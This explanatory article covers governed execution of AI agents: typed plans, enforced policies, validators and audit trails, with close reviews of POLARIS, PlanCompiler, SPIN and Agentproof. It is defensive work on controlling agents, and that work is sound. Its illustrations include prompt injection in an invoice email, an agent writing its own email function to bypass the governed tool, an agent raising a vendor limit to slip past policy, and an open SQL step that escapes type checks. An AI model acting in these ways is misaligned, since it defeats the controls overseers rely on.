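# Governed Execution of AI Agents with Typed Plans, Enforced Policies, Validators and Audit Trails

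## What governed agent execution is

Governed agent execution is a way of building AI agents in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary software controls whether they happen. The model writes a plan in a fixed format. Separate programs check the plan and its actions against explicit rules. They block anything that breaks a rule or send it to a person, and they keep a record of the run. Most published designs target business software, where a wrong action costs money and people will later want to know who allowed it.

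An agent here is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that the model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so the same agent can handle the same task differently from one run to the next. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as `send_payment(vendor, amount)`. The surrounding software then runs the function. Some functions only read data, while others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a payment sent or a record deleted. Side effects can be harder to correct than bad text, since money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

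The phrase dates from January 2026, when *POLARIS* (Moslemi, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) used "typed planning and governed execution" as its subtitle. The paper describes an invoice-processing system built at Accenture. In April, *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) described "governed agent execution" as a line of work that uses typed planning under explicit policies, with validators guarding execution and a strong audit record. It gave POLARIS as the example. The label is not standard, and other 2026 papers call similar approaches bounded autonomy, behavior contracts or runtime governance.

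### Rules in prompts and rules in software

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts. For example, the prompt might tell the agent never to pay an invoice above the vendor's limit without approval. Such an instruction makes the agent "statistically less likely" to break the rule, according to Kaptein and colleagues, but the model may still ignore or misread it. The model may also follow a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data it reads, as if it came from the user. If the model then attempts a payment that breaks the rule, nothing blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes prompt rules as a best-effort heuristic.

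A program that sits between the tool call and the payment function can enforce the same rule. It compares the amount with the limit, and if the amount is too high and no approval exists, the function does not run, whatever the model writes. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and their design assumes nothing about how it reasons. A rule in the prompt reduces the number of attempts to break it, while an enforced rule determines what happens to each attempt.

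*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) includes a small test of the difference on an agent that answers investment questions. The coded checks stayed stable when the researchers swapped the underlying model, and the guarantees to readers disappeared when they removed the coded gate. The researchers count this as evidence about engineering, and it does not show that the investment answers were good.

Ordinary access control is also real enforcement, but it only allows or forbids a whole type of action. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to send payments, but the company wants to set conditions on each payment, and sometimes on what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an outside email. The agent has permission for each step, but doing one after the other leaks confidential data.

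### One invoice, four parts

Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers receives an emailed scan of an invoice for 12,400 from a vendor whose limit is 10,000. The company requires a manager to approve any invoice above the limit. The email includes an instruction to pay, but no approval is attached.

The model first writes a typed plan: read the invoice, validate its fields, look up the vendor's terms, settle approval, pay. Each step declares what kind of data it takes and returns, so software can check that the steps fit together before any of them runs. A plan that feeds the raw scan into the payment step fails this check, because that step takes a validated invoice record. In Harikumar's system, the model can only pick steps from a fixed list, and the software rejects any plan that names an unknown step, contains a cycle or omits a required parameter. The typed plan thus limits what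 the model can request and shows all the steps before the first side effect. It does not prevent an overpayment like the 12,400, because a plan can be well typed and still pay a vendor too much.

Catching the overpayment is the job of the policy, an explicit rule that software can read. Moslemi and colleagues have one that fits the case almost exactly. For a known vendor *v* and an invoice *i*, a violation occurs if

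*a(i) > τ(v)* and no approval is attached,

where *a(i)* is the invoice total and *τ(v)* the vendor's threshold. Here 12,400 is greater than 10,000 and there is no approval, so the rule fires. A policy engine, the program that evaluates such rules, returns allow, deny or escalate. In this company it would escalate, and the payment would wait at an approval gate until a manager consents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, wants a richer set of answers, among them changing a call's arguments and rolling back an action already taken. For this invoice, changing the arguments might mean paying 10,000 and holding the rest, which an accountant may or may not thank the software for.

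The policy compares two numbers, and both have to be right. A validator is a check that a plan, a value or an action must pass before execution continues. For an invoice, it might confirm that the vendor's name is present, that the date is not in the future and that the line items add up to the total. If the software misreads a total of 12,400 as 2,400 because the scan is poor, the policy engine will allow the payment, correctly applying its rule to the wrong number. A validator that adds up the line items would probably detect the 10,000 discrepancy.

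The audit trail stores the plan, the values the software read, the rule that fired, the manager's decision and the payment. It does not block payments, but it lets an auditor review them later. If an auditor asks months afterward why a vendor with a limit of 10,000 received 12,400, the record shows whether a named manager approved the payment.

### The reference monitor

The enforcing part of this design is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a US Air Force panel on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about malicious users who had legitimate access and could write programs to attack the system. It proposed a component called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the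 program's user may do. Anderson pictured this list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. An agent can be added to such a table as another row, but its cell for `send_payment` has to hold a condition instead of a word like "read" or "write".

Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson (1972) stated the size requirement more strongly in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, requiring that people be able to prove the mechanism correct.

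The report applied these requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was switched off for most of the operating system's code whenever it did work on a user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was considered the monitor, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several deliberate break-in exercises had also succeeded, which showed that the system was open to tampering.

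Agents can fail in the same ways. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent with permission to run code that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the governed email tool. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) tries to prevent such bypasses by never giving the agent direct access to anything that changes company records; the business application carries out each approved action itself. Tampering can be as simple as editing a record. An agent that can edit the vendor table could raise the limit to 15,000 and then pay the invoice without violating the policy. Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that let an agent alter the policy or the monitor's state, because their guarantee would not hold in those cases.

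Anderson also stated the monitor's assumptions, which include reliable user identification, physical security and working hardware. A monitor of this kind can only block actions, so it cannot make the agent do the right thing next.

### Default deny and failing closed

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Applied to agents, this means default deny, where the software refuses any action that no policy permits. If the accounts agent proposes a refund and no policy covers refunds, the software blocks it. If the software allowed actions by default, the refund would go out, and the company would be safe only if someone had anticipated every bad action. The drawback of default deny is that the agent stalls on harmless actions nobody foresaw.

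Failing closed means blocking an action when a check on it breaks. For example, if the lookup of the vendor's limit times out, the policy engine can't compare the 12,400 payment with the limit, so a system that fails closed holds the payment. A system that fails open would send it. In Tallam's architecture, an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it has positively confirmed it.

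The wording of a rule can undo these intentions. In the policy language of Palumbo and colleagues, a denial always overrides a permission, and if no rule produces either, a default chosen by the operator applies. The engine treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the rule is "deny if the amount is above the limit" and the limit is missing from the data, the engine derives no denial, so the payment goes out when the default is to allow. The rule "allow if the amount is within the limit or an approval exists", with a default of deny, stops the payment when the same data is missing.

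### Validators made of code and validators made of models

A validator can be ordinary code or a second language model. Code gives a deterministic check, meaning the same input always gets the same result, so a persuasive covering email can't change the finding that 12,400 is more than 10,000. But code checks only what it was written to check. Harikumar's validator runs seven tests on every plan, with no warnings-only mode, yet for a filtering step it confirms only that a condition is present, not that the condition makes sense. During development, plans could omit the sort direction, and the output came back in the wrong order without failing any check. Harikumar fixed this by making the direction a required parameter.

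A model can judge matters that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether the services on an invoice resemble what the company ordered. It can also make unpredictable mistakes. According to *Soteria* (2026), systems that use a second model to check compliance inherit its "probabilistic failure modes", and a checker that reads the same email as the agent can be misled by the same hidden instruction. Model-based checking also has practical drawbacks. PolicyGuard, discussed in *NOMOS* (2026), uses a model to read the dialogue and check every tool call. Its developers reported worse results after replacing that model, and the NOMOS researchers found that their own rebuild of PolicyGuard made runs 74% longer on average.

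Many designs mix checks made by code with checks made by a model. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) separates them in principle, giving permissions and arithmetic to code and questions of meaning to a model, with "indeterminate" as a possible verdict beside pass and fail. The mixture is less obvious in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026). Its blocking rules begin with keyword matching, but when a request resembles the triggers of several policies written in ordinary language, a model picks which policy applies. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) has the strictest separation, in which the model chooses the next step and every control is conventional software. Only controls of this kind have a chance of being small enough to test completely, as Anderson requires, because nobody can test a large language model that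 thoroughly.

### Five questions for any such system

A demonstration in which the software stops the 12,400 payment shows only that one rule held for one action, so a buyer or an auditor needs to ask further questions.

1. **Does every action pass the check?** A gate on `send_payment` means little if the agent also has a browser and the password to the bank's website. Checks on whole plans have a further difficulty: Tallam concedes that the software now used to run agents seldom offers a point at which to intercept a plan as it forms.

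2. **Is the rule the right one?** Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user wants, and a bad policy faithfully enforced falls outside their guarantee. A limit on single invoices does not stop a vendor who sends two for 6,200. Even careful writers slip. Moslemi and colleagues exempt approved invoices from the threshold rule in their main text but not in the version in their appendix, so a 12,400 invoice with a manager's approval passes under one and is a violation under the other. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do, is the field's bottleneck.

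3. **Are the facts it relies on true?** A policy engine takes the amount, the vendor and the approval as given. On a handful of deliberately noisy scans, POLARIS missed two of the three policy violations, which Moslemi and colleagues put down to errors in reading the documents.

4. **Does the task still get done?** An agent that refuses everything breaks no rules. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. If an agent handles 100 invoices and deals properly with 60, the rate is 60%, however many bad payments the software blocked along the way. In the workload reported in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), stronger intervention cost 3.8 percentage points of task completion and brought more false alarms and delay. That is a price many finance departments would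 pay, though nothing guarantees that it stays so low elsewhere.

5. **Can the record be trusted?** If one program both makes the decisions and writes the log, an intruder who controls it can falsify both. Tallam proposes signing each record and chaining the records together, so that an alteration or a deletion shows. Whoever steals the signing key can still forge entries, and for that reason Tallam wants the integrity of the log to rest on something outside the component that makes the decisions.

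## A published system in full: the POLARIS invoice pipeline

POLARIS, Accenture's invoice-processing system, combines typed plans, policies, validators and an audit trail. Moslemi and colleagues wrote the POLARIS paper for an AAAI workshop, and two of the five authors list University of California affiliations.

The system has thirteen components, including a planner, a document parser, a validator, a risk checker and an approver. Each component declares its data types, what must be true before and after it runs, and whether it has side effects. It also has tags for segregation of duties, the accounting principle that nobody should approve their own payment. The invoice from the previous section, an emailed scan for 12,400 from a vendor with a limit of 10,000, can serve as a test case for each stage.

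### The task record

A language model first turns the email into a task record in JSON, a text format for structured data. The record holds the kind of task, the file's name and type, the time, the source and any instruction that came with the file. Ordinary code then extracts the last JSON object from the model's reply. If it finds none, it returns an error with the raw reply attached, so later steps can escalate the case without moving any money.

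For the test invoice, the supplier's "please pay" would presumably go into the instruction field. Moslemi and colleagues do not describe any check on whether an instruction comes from an employee or a supplier.

### Five plans and one choice

The planner is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It writes five plans, each a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. A plan is feasible if the data types fit along every arrow, the steps follow a compliant order and not too many run at once. The researchers hard-coded some of the ordering. For example, a plan must fetch the vendor's policy before any irreversible action, and approval must come after validation and risk control.

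The five plans must also differ in their components, arrows or order, so that they aren't near-copies of the same idea. The planner searches for the set of plans with the highest total plausibility, *Σ s(p)*, in which every plan is feasible and no two are equivalent. Because the order is fixed for an invoice, the plans will probably differ mainly in which optional checks they include.

A second model, a GPT-5 reasoning model, then picks the plan *p* with the highest score:

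*U(p) = w₁ · compliance + w₂ · sequencing + w₃ · parsimony + w₄ · prior*

Compliance covers whether the plan uses permitted components and meets the policies. Sequencing rewards a safe order of steps, parsimony rewards fewer steps, and the prior is the planner's own score for the plan. The researchers fix the first three weights without giving their values, and they do not explain how they set the fourth. The model returns only the number of the chosen plan and a short reason. The formula therefore describes what the model should consider, with no sign that any program adds up the terms.

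In a sum like this, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. Suppose all the weights are 1. A plan with every check might score 1.0 for compliance, 1.0 for sequencing, 0.5 for parsimony and 0.7 for the prior, or 3.2 in total. A shorter plan without risk control might score 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, or 3.4, and rank higher. To guard against this, before scoring, POLARIS discards any plan that breaks a hard constraint.

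Work on other kinds of selection suggests that this filter matters a great deal. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested ways of choosing among candidate answers to reasoning problems. Changing which candidates were admissible, while keeping the judging model's scores the same, moved the results from ten points below a simple majority vote to the best of the methods tested. Picking one winner from a group is also harder for a model than comparing two candidates. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), model judges were less accurate when they had to find the one sound run among four to seven flawed ones.

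The filter may not have worked in the one example that Moslemi and colleagues show in detail. The chosen plan runs the parser, the validator, policy retrieval and approval, but it lacks the risk control step that the hard-coded rules require before approval. Either the diagram leaves out a step or the software accepted a plan that it should have discarded.

### Scheduling

The scheduler starts a step once all the steps it depends on have finished. The parser runs first. Policy retrieval, risk control, anomaly detection and the matching of records against the company's ledgers then run in parallel, and approval and reporting start once all four have finished. The scheduler can also change the graph during a run. It adds a verification step if the anomaly score is high, and may skip optional reconciliation if the risk is low.

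This scheme seems to be missing an arrow from policy retrieval to risk control. Risk control applies the vendor's policy, which policy retrieval has to fetch first, yet the researchers list the two as independent checks that run at the same time. In working software, risk control would have to wait for the policy, because without it there would be no limit to compare with the 12,400.

### The repair loop

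Moslemi and colleagues regard misread documents as the dominant failure in this kind of office work, so they put a repair loop between the parser and the validator. The loop starts if a required field is missing, if the parser's confidence in a field is too low, or if the values break a rule such as line items adding up to the total. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
record = parse(task)
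repeat at most 3 times:
    result = validate(record)
    if result is "pass": leave the loop
    faults = explain(result, record)
    record = merge(record, parse(task, faults))
if validate(record) is "pass": return record
otherwise: return fallback(record)
```

If the line items show that the parser misread the total on the test invoice, it rereads only the total, with hints about where to find it on the page. The system allows up to three repairs, so it reads a document at most four times. If the record still fails, the system sends the case to a person or to a restricted path that does not allow approval.

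Some similar systems are less strict at this point. The self-correcting design in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) also stops after three corrections, but it then passes on its most confident reading with a low-confidence flag that someone downstream has to notice.

It is unclear whether the second and third repairs help much, because Moslemi and colleagues do not report how often their loop ran or how many fields it corrected. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tested repair on a different task, in which a model writes claims about structured data and software checks them. With one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, a second pass gave no statistically detectable gain over the first.

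The loop also ends when the checks pass, and a wrong value can pass them. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) describes a receipt dated 7/6/2016 that text recognition software read as "7/0z018". Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, turned this into 7/02/2018, a correctly formatted past date that would be accepted by a validator checking for format and future dates. Across 347 receipts, the model found over 99% of the fields in both clean transcripts and the software's output, but the share of values it got exactly right fell from 69% on the transcripts to 57% on the software's output.

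### Policy rules and the two thresholds

Once the fields pass validation, policy retrieval looks up the vendor and returns its limit, currency and terms. Risk control turns these into executable checks. The three basic violations are an unknown vendor, a currency that differs from the one in the policy, and an amount over the limit. A hard violation stops the process and a soft one escalates it, but the researchers do not say which violations are hard.

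The third rule has two versions. The main text exempts approved invoices, while the appendix formula checks only whether *a(i) > τ(v)*. Under the appendix version, the test invoice still violates the rule after a manager approves it. If the violation is hard, the company can never pay this invoice through POLARIS, and if it is soft, the invoice goes back to a manager who has already approved it. This looks like a mistake in the formula, since the appendix describes the rule shortly before as a "threshold breach without approval".

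Even the main-text version does not specify what counts as an attached approval. POLARIS's own approval component runs after the policy checks, so the approval must arrive with the invoice or come from elsewhere in the company. A dishonest supplier could attach a forged approval, and the researchers describe no way to verify it.

The POLARIS paper also lists some extensions. One looks for invoices with the same vendor and invoice number within a set period, so it would not catch a large bill split into two invoices with different numbers. Another treats an invoice as a violation if its purchase order, delivery record or approval is missing. A third adds up the weights of the rules an invoice breaks and uses the sum to choose between automatic approval, review and blocking.

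### The anomaly check

A payment can be within the limit and still be odd for that vendor. POLARIS measures this by comparing the amount *x* with the vendor's usual amounts:

*z = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)*

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the amounts from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. POLARIS flags an invoice if *z* is above 3.5.

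Take a vendor whose past invoices were for 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,200. The median is 1,050. The distances from it are 150, 50, 0, 50 and 150, so the MAD is 50. A new invoice for 1,400 is 350 away from the median, which gives

*z = 350 / (1.4826 × 50) ≈ 4.7*

and the software flags it. For this vendor, any amount below about 791 or above about 1,309 would be flagged.

The method and the cut-off come from quality control. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) explain that the ordinary score, based on the mean and the standard deviation, works badly on small samples because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. In a sample of ten, no score can exceed 2.85, so a cut-off of 3 would never flag anything. One extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggested a cut-off of 3.5 to label values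 for further investigation, and POLARIS uses it for the same purpose, since a flagged invoice leads to a hold, a ticket or a human review.

With so few invoices, small choices in the software can change the result. If the software counts the new 1,400 among the vendor's amounts, the median becomes 1,075, the MAD doubles to 100, and *z* drops to about 2.2, so it lets the same invoice through. Moslemi and colleagues write that each outcome refreshes the baselines, which suggests that they leave the new invoice out, but they do not say so.

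A vendor who charges exactly 500 every month has a MAD of zero, and the formula would divide by zero, so POLARIS instead uses figures for the vendor's sector or currency, or for all vendors. An invoice for 700 may look ordinary against those figures even though it is the vendor's first change in years.

A date rule also treats any issue, due or payment date after today as anomalous. Applied literally, it would flag every invoice with 30 days to pay. The tested software probably didn't apply it literally, because it raised no false alarms on the researchers' clean invoices.

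### Outputs, and which checks are code

POLARIS outputs a validated record of the invoice, a decision to approve, hold or reject it, the reasons for that decision, any alerts, and a trace. The trace contains the chosen plan, each step's inputs and outputs, the repairs and the timing. POLARIS also uses these logs to update the planner's examples and the anomaly baselines, so a vendor who raised prices slowly enough could shift the baseline without being flagged.

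How much of this pipeline a company can rely on depends on which steps are ordinary code, and Moslemi and colleagues do not make that clear. They describe the whole library of components, including the scheduler, as "GPT-backed", but some of the checks are fixed formulas that would be easy to program.

| Step | What carries it out, as far as the researchers say |
|---|---|
| Task record | A model writes it and code extracts the JSON |
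| Five plans | GPT-4o, with some hard-coded rules on order |
| Choice of plan | A GPT-5 reasoning model |
| Scheduling | Fixed dependency rules, probably code |
| Reading the scan | Text recognition software and a model |
| Validating the fields | Unclear |
| Policy rules | "Executable checks", probably code |
| Anomaly score | A fixed formula, probably code |
| Approval | A GPT-backed component that writes a reasoned decision |

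The validator is the most important gap in this table, because if it is a model, the repair loop inherits its unpredictable mistakes.

### Results on 40 invoices

The researchers created 40 synthetic invoices, ten for each of four scenarios: clean invoices, a month-end batch, unknown vendors, and noisy or misaligned scans. In the results below, precision is the share of the system's positive answers that were correct, recall is the share of true cases it found, and F1 combines the two.

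| Task | Cases scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading fields | 160 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Flagging policy violations, all scenarios | 28 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Flagging policy violations, noisy scans only | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Flagging anomalies | 26 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The abstract advertises precision of 0.95 to 1.00 for anomalies and leaves out the policy violations, which are the weaker result and arguably the more important one for a governed system. (The 0.95 appears to be the F1 for anomalies, since every precision figure in that table is 1.00.)

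The anomaly result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled an invoice as a true anomaly if it scored above 3.5 on the same formula that the detector uses. The test therefore shows that the pipeline almost always gave the formula the right numbers, but not whether an accountant would have found the flagged invoices strange or whether the formula missed strange ones.

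The policy test is limited in a different way, because its labels cover only one of the three rules, the one about unknown vendors. An invoice over its vendor's limit, like the test invoice, did not count as a violation in the labels, so the results cannot show which version of the threshold rule the software contained.

The samples are also very small. The system found 9 of 11 violations, a rate with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 98%. The recall of 0.33 on noisy scans is based on three violations. Twelve of the 40 invoices, including four noisy scans, are missing from the policy results, and the researchers do not explain why.

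A missed violation did not necessarily lead to a wrong approval. In the detailed example, a noisy scan, the system could not look up the vendor's policy because fields were missing or invalid, and the approval component returned "approved: false", as a system that fails closed should. But the paper does not report how many of the 40 final decisions were correct, so readers cannot calculate a safe success rate from its results.

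### Results on real receipts

The second test used SROIE, a public collection of scanned receipts that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) created for the contest described in *ICDAR2019 Competition on Scanned Receipt OCR and Information Extraction*. The task is to extract the company, address, date and total. POLARIS reached an F1 of 0.81. It correctly extracted 85% of the companies and addresses, but only 76% of the dates and totals.

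The system got the total wrong on about one receipt in four, which is worrying because every rule about amounts depends on that field. The published rates match 321 correct fields out of 399, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 receipts rather than the whole test set.

An F1 of 0.81 was not a strong score on SROIE even then. The 2019 winner reached 0.90 with hand-written text patterns and a word list for correcting errors, although Huang and colleagues report that more than half of the entries scored below 0.80. The comparison is somewhat unfair to POLARIS, because the contestants could train on 600 receipts from the same collection. Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 would probably do better.

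The method of extraction can matter as much as the model. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) reports an F1 of 78% with a plain request and 95% with an iterative strategy. Its invoices differ from those used with POLARIS, so the scores provide little direct evidence about that system. But because iteration can change results this much, a test of the repair loop would need a comparison run without it.

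### The missing comparisons

Moslemi and colleagues did not do such a run. Their evaluation shows that the parts can work together: one model can plan, another can choose a plan, the checks can run in order, and the system can produce a full trace. It doesn't show whether any single part improves the results. Perhaps a single fixed plan would have handled all 40 invoices equally well, in which case the five plans and the rubric added work for no benefit. The researchers claim better recall on noisy documents than simpler systems that combine text recognition with rules, but they give no figures for those systems.

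Such a test is not hard to set up. Ozaki and Patel (2026), in *SPIN*, tested a similar check-and-repair loop on industrial maintenance plans, comparing results with and without it on 141 plans for each of five models. The share of correctly formatted plans rose from 70% to 100% for one model and did not change for another. They also disabled other parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed.

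The researchers did not test POLARIS against attacks either. Noisy scans are hard to read, but they do not contain forged approvals or hidden instructions to raise a vendor's limit. The invoices were synthetic and the receipts came from a public collection, so no company's money depended on the decisions. In the abstract, the researchers also credit POLARIS with "reducing human intervention", but they do not report how many of the 40 invoices were sent to a person.

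## Tests of checking a plan before it runs

Researchers have tested static checks, which examine a plan without running it, more directly on systems simpler than POLARIS. A static check can determine anything that depends only on the plan, such as whether every step exists or whether payment comes after approval, but not anything that depends on data the software has not read yet. A plan that passes the checks is well formed, but many well-formed plans are incorrect because running them does not do what the user wanted.

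### Seven checks on a small plan

PlanCompiler, Harikumar's system, builds small data-processing programs. The model picks steps from a list of 25, each with a fixed input type and output type. Suppose a user wants all invoices over 10,000 from a spreadsheet, stored in a database and exported with the largest first. The model might write this plan:

| Step | Takes | Returns | Parameters in the plan |
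|---|---|---|---|
| `CSVParser` | file path | table | file: invoices.csv |
| `DataFilter` | table | table | condition: amount > 10000 |
| `SQLiteConnector` | table | database connection | database and table names |
| `DataSorter` | table | table | sort by: amount |
| `CSVExporter` | table | file path | file: large.csv |

The plan contains two mistakes. PlanCompiler's validator runs seven checks on it:

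1. **Every step is on the list.** The plan passes. If the model had invented a step called `PayInvoice`, the validator would stop here, because the later checks assume that the steps exist.
2. **Every connection joins two steps in the plan.** The plan passes.
3. **The types match along every connection.** The plan fails, because `SQLiteConnector` returns a database connection and `DataSorter` takes a table.
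4. **There are no cycles.** The validator keeps removing steps that have no incoming connection. If it gets stuck before removing them all, the plan contains a cycle. This plan passes.
5. **No step stands alone.** The plan passes.
6. **Every step after the first has exactly one input.** The plan passes. This check rules out plans that merge two tables, which PlanCompiler can't run.
7. **Every required parameter is present.** The plan fails, because `DataSorter` also needs a sort direction.

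The validator rejects the plan before any code runs. To repair it, the model would have to add the sort direction and insert a `QueryEngine` step before the sorter to query the database and return a table. Once a plan passes, ordinary software joins pre-written code for each step into a Python program without further input from the model.

The repaired plan would also pass if the filter were `amount < 10000`, and would then export all the small invoices. The third check also has a gap, because PlanCompiler has a `Logger` step that accepts and returns any type, and the validator lets "any" match everything. Under the published rules, putting `Logger` between the database connector and the sorter would hide the original type error, and the program would presumably crash when it ran.

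### The 300-task experiment

In the experiment, published in April 2026, Harikumar gave PlanCompiler 300 tasks in six sets of 50. The planner was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python programs directly from the same task descriptions. Each system tried each task three times with no chance to correct mistakes, and a task counted as a success only if all three tries succeeded.

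| Set of 50 tasks | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 steps | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| 5–8 steps | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| 8–10 steps | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| More than 10 steps | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| Column names, data types and missing values | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| Storing data in a database and reading it back | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| **All 300** | **278 (93%)** | **202 (67%)** | **187 (62%)** |

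The model calls cost $0.36 for PlanCompiler, $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude.

PlanCompiler's higher success rate probably comes from its pre-written steps, which leave the model much less code to get wrong. The seven checks did not raise it, because PlanCompiler has no repair loop. When the validator rejects a plan, the task fails, so a check of this kind can only make a failure happen earlier and more safely.

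The comparison also favours PlanCompiler in some ways. Harikumar designed the tasks to suit PlanCompiler's list of steps. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from using different column names from the ones the test looked for, such as "total" or "frequency" instead of "count". PlanCompiler's counting step always uses "count". If those failures had been scored as successes, GPT-4.1 would have reached about 82%.

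The tests of success were also fairly shallow. They checked whether a file existed, whether it had a certain column and number of rows, whether its rows were in order, and whether the program printed certain text. None compared the whole output with a correct answer.

Finally, the test software repaired some plans before they reached the validator. If the model's list of connections was malformed or incomplete, or pointed backwards, the software replaced it with a chain from each step to the next. Such a chain can't contain a cycle or an unconnected step, so the experiment barely tested the checks on connections. The results also don't separate the repaired plans from the others.

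Ozaki and Patel's SPIN has a repair loop. Its validator applies four rules: the plan's four lists (tasks, agents, dependencies and expected outputs) must have equal lengths, the numbering must be consecutive, a step may depend only on earlier steps, and every agent must be on an approved list. With the loop, the share of valid plans rose from 94% to 100% for IBM's Granite 4 Small, but only from 2% to 17% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

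The full SPIN system also cut the number of executed tasks from 1,061 to 623 and raised the rate of accomplished tasks from 0.64 to 0.71. But the system includes a model that stops a plan early once the answer looks sufficient, so it is unclear how much the validator contributed to these changes. Ozaki and Patel describe validity as "not a task-level success judgment".

### The open SQL step

PlanCompiler failed on 22 tasks. In nine, the validator found a type error, usually because the model had confused a database connection with the path to a database file. In the other 13, the plan passed all seven checks and the program ran without errors, but the output was wrong.

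These 13 tasks asked for grouped counts, such as the number of invoices per vendor. PlanCompiler has a step for this, `Aggregator`, whose output column is always called "count". The model instead used `QueryEngine`, which accepts any SQL query. Its query contained `COUNT(*)`, so the database named the column `COUNT(*)`. The validator could determine that `QueryEngine` takes a database connection and returns a table, but it did not inspect the query.

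The model had two valid ways to count, and it used the one that the types did not constrain. Harikumar calls this "constraint evasion", although nothing suggests that the model was trying to avoid a rule.

In this benchmark the damage was a wrong column name, and the counts may well have been right. The same gap would be more serious in an agent that handles payments. If the agent had a general SQL step and a database account with write permission, a query could raise a vendor's limit, and a type checker could not distinguish that plan from one that only looks the limit up. One such open step undoes much of the benefit of a fixed list, so reviewers should look first for steps that accept free text and run it as code.

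A designer can remove the SQL step or restrict it to a few approved queries, but then the agent can no longer answer questions that nobody planned for.

### Checking a whole workflow

PlanCompiler checks a new plan for every task. In many agent frameworks, developers define the workflow once, as a graph of model calls, tools and human steps, and the agent takes a route through it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such graphs before deployment. It extracts the graph from code written for one of four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK), then looks for faults such as a step with no way onward, an end point that no route reaches, or the absence of any human step.

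The researchers ran the plan check on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had a structural defect and ten had no human step. In one workflow, an assistant sorts incoming email and drafts replies, but nothing connects the drafting step for normal-priority messages to the sending step. Those replies would never go out, and no error would appear. Ordinary testing would find this only if someone tried a normal-priority email.

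The shares do not show how common such faults are in real companies, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included mistakes. They also concede that some of the ten workflows without a human step were low-risk and may not have needed one.

The rule behind the figure of ten is weak because it requires only that a human step exist somewhere in the graph. An invoice workflow that sends large invoices to a manager would pass even if a separate branch for urgent invoices led straight to payment. Agentproof has a stricter optional check that deletes all the human steps from the graph and then looks for a route to the payment tool. This check would find the urgent branch.

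Both versions rely on labels. In LangGraph workflows, the software recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would misclassify a step called `manager_approval`, and it would presumably accept one called `human_review` even if a model did the reviewing.

Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events. In one workflow, its static check found a missing review after an email draft, which ten random simulated runs had all failed to detect. But the rules can be wrong. One example in the paper, `deploy -> F approve`, is meant to require approval for software deployments. As the paper defines it, the rule requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. A payment rule in the same form would let the money go out before approval, and an agent that made one payment and never got approval would not break it.

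### Using only approved programs

Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, describe a system built at the software company MasterControl that answers questions about company data. The model does no planning and only turns the user's question into a precise request. Fixed rules then pick a program that people wrote and tested in advance. If no program fits, the system asks for clarification or declines to answer.

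The researchers compared this design with agents that wrote their own database queries, using eleven questions about synthetic manufacturing data. The agents ran on three small open models with 8 billion parameters each. The system with approved programs gave a fully correct answer in all 110 of its runs, while the agents gave none in 330 runs.

To pass, an answer had to have the right number and the right supporting records, and the same query had to work on four altered versions of the data. In five runs an agent found the right number, 17, on the original data, but it mislabelled the evidence, and its query returned nothing when there were no matching records.

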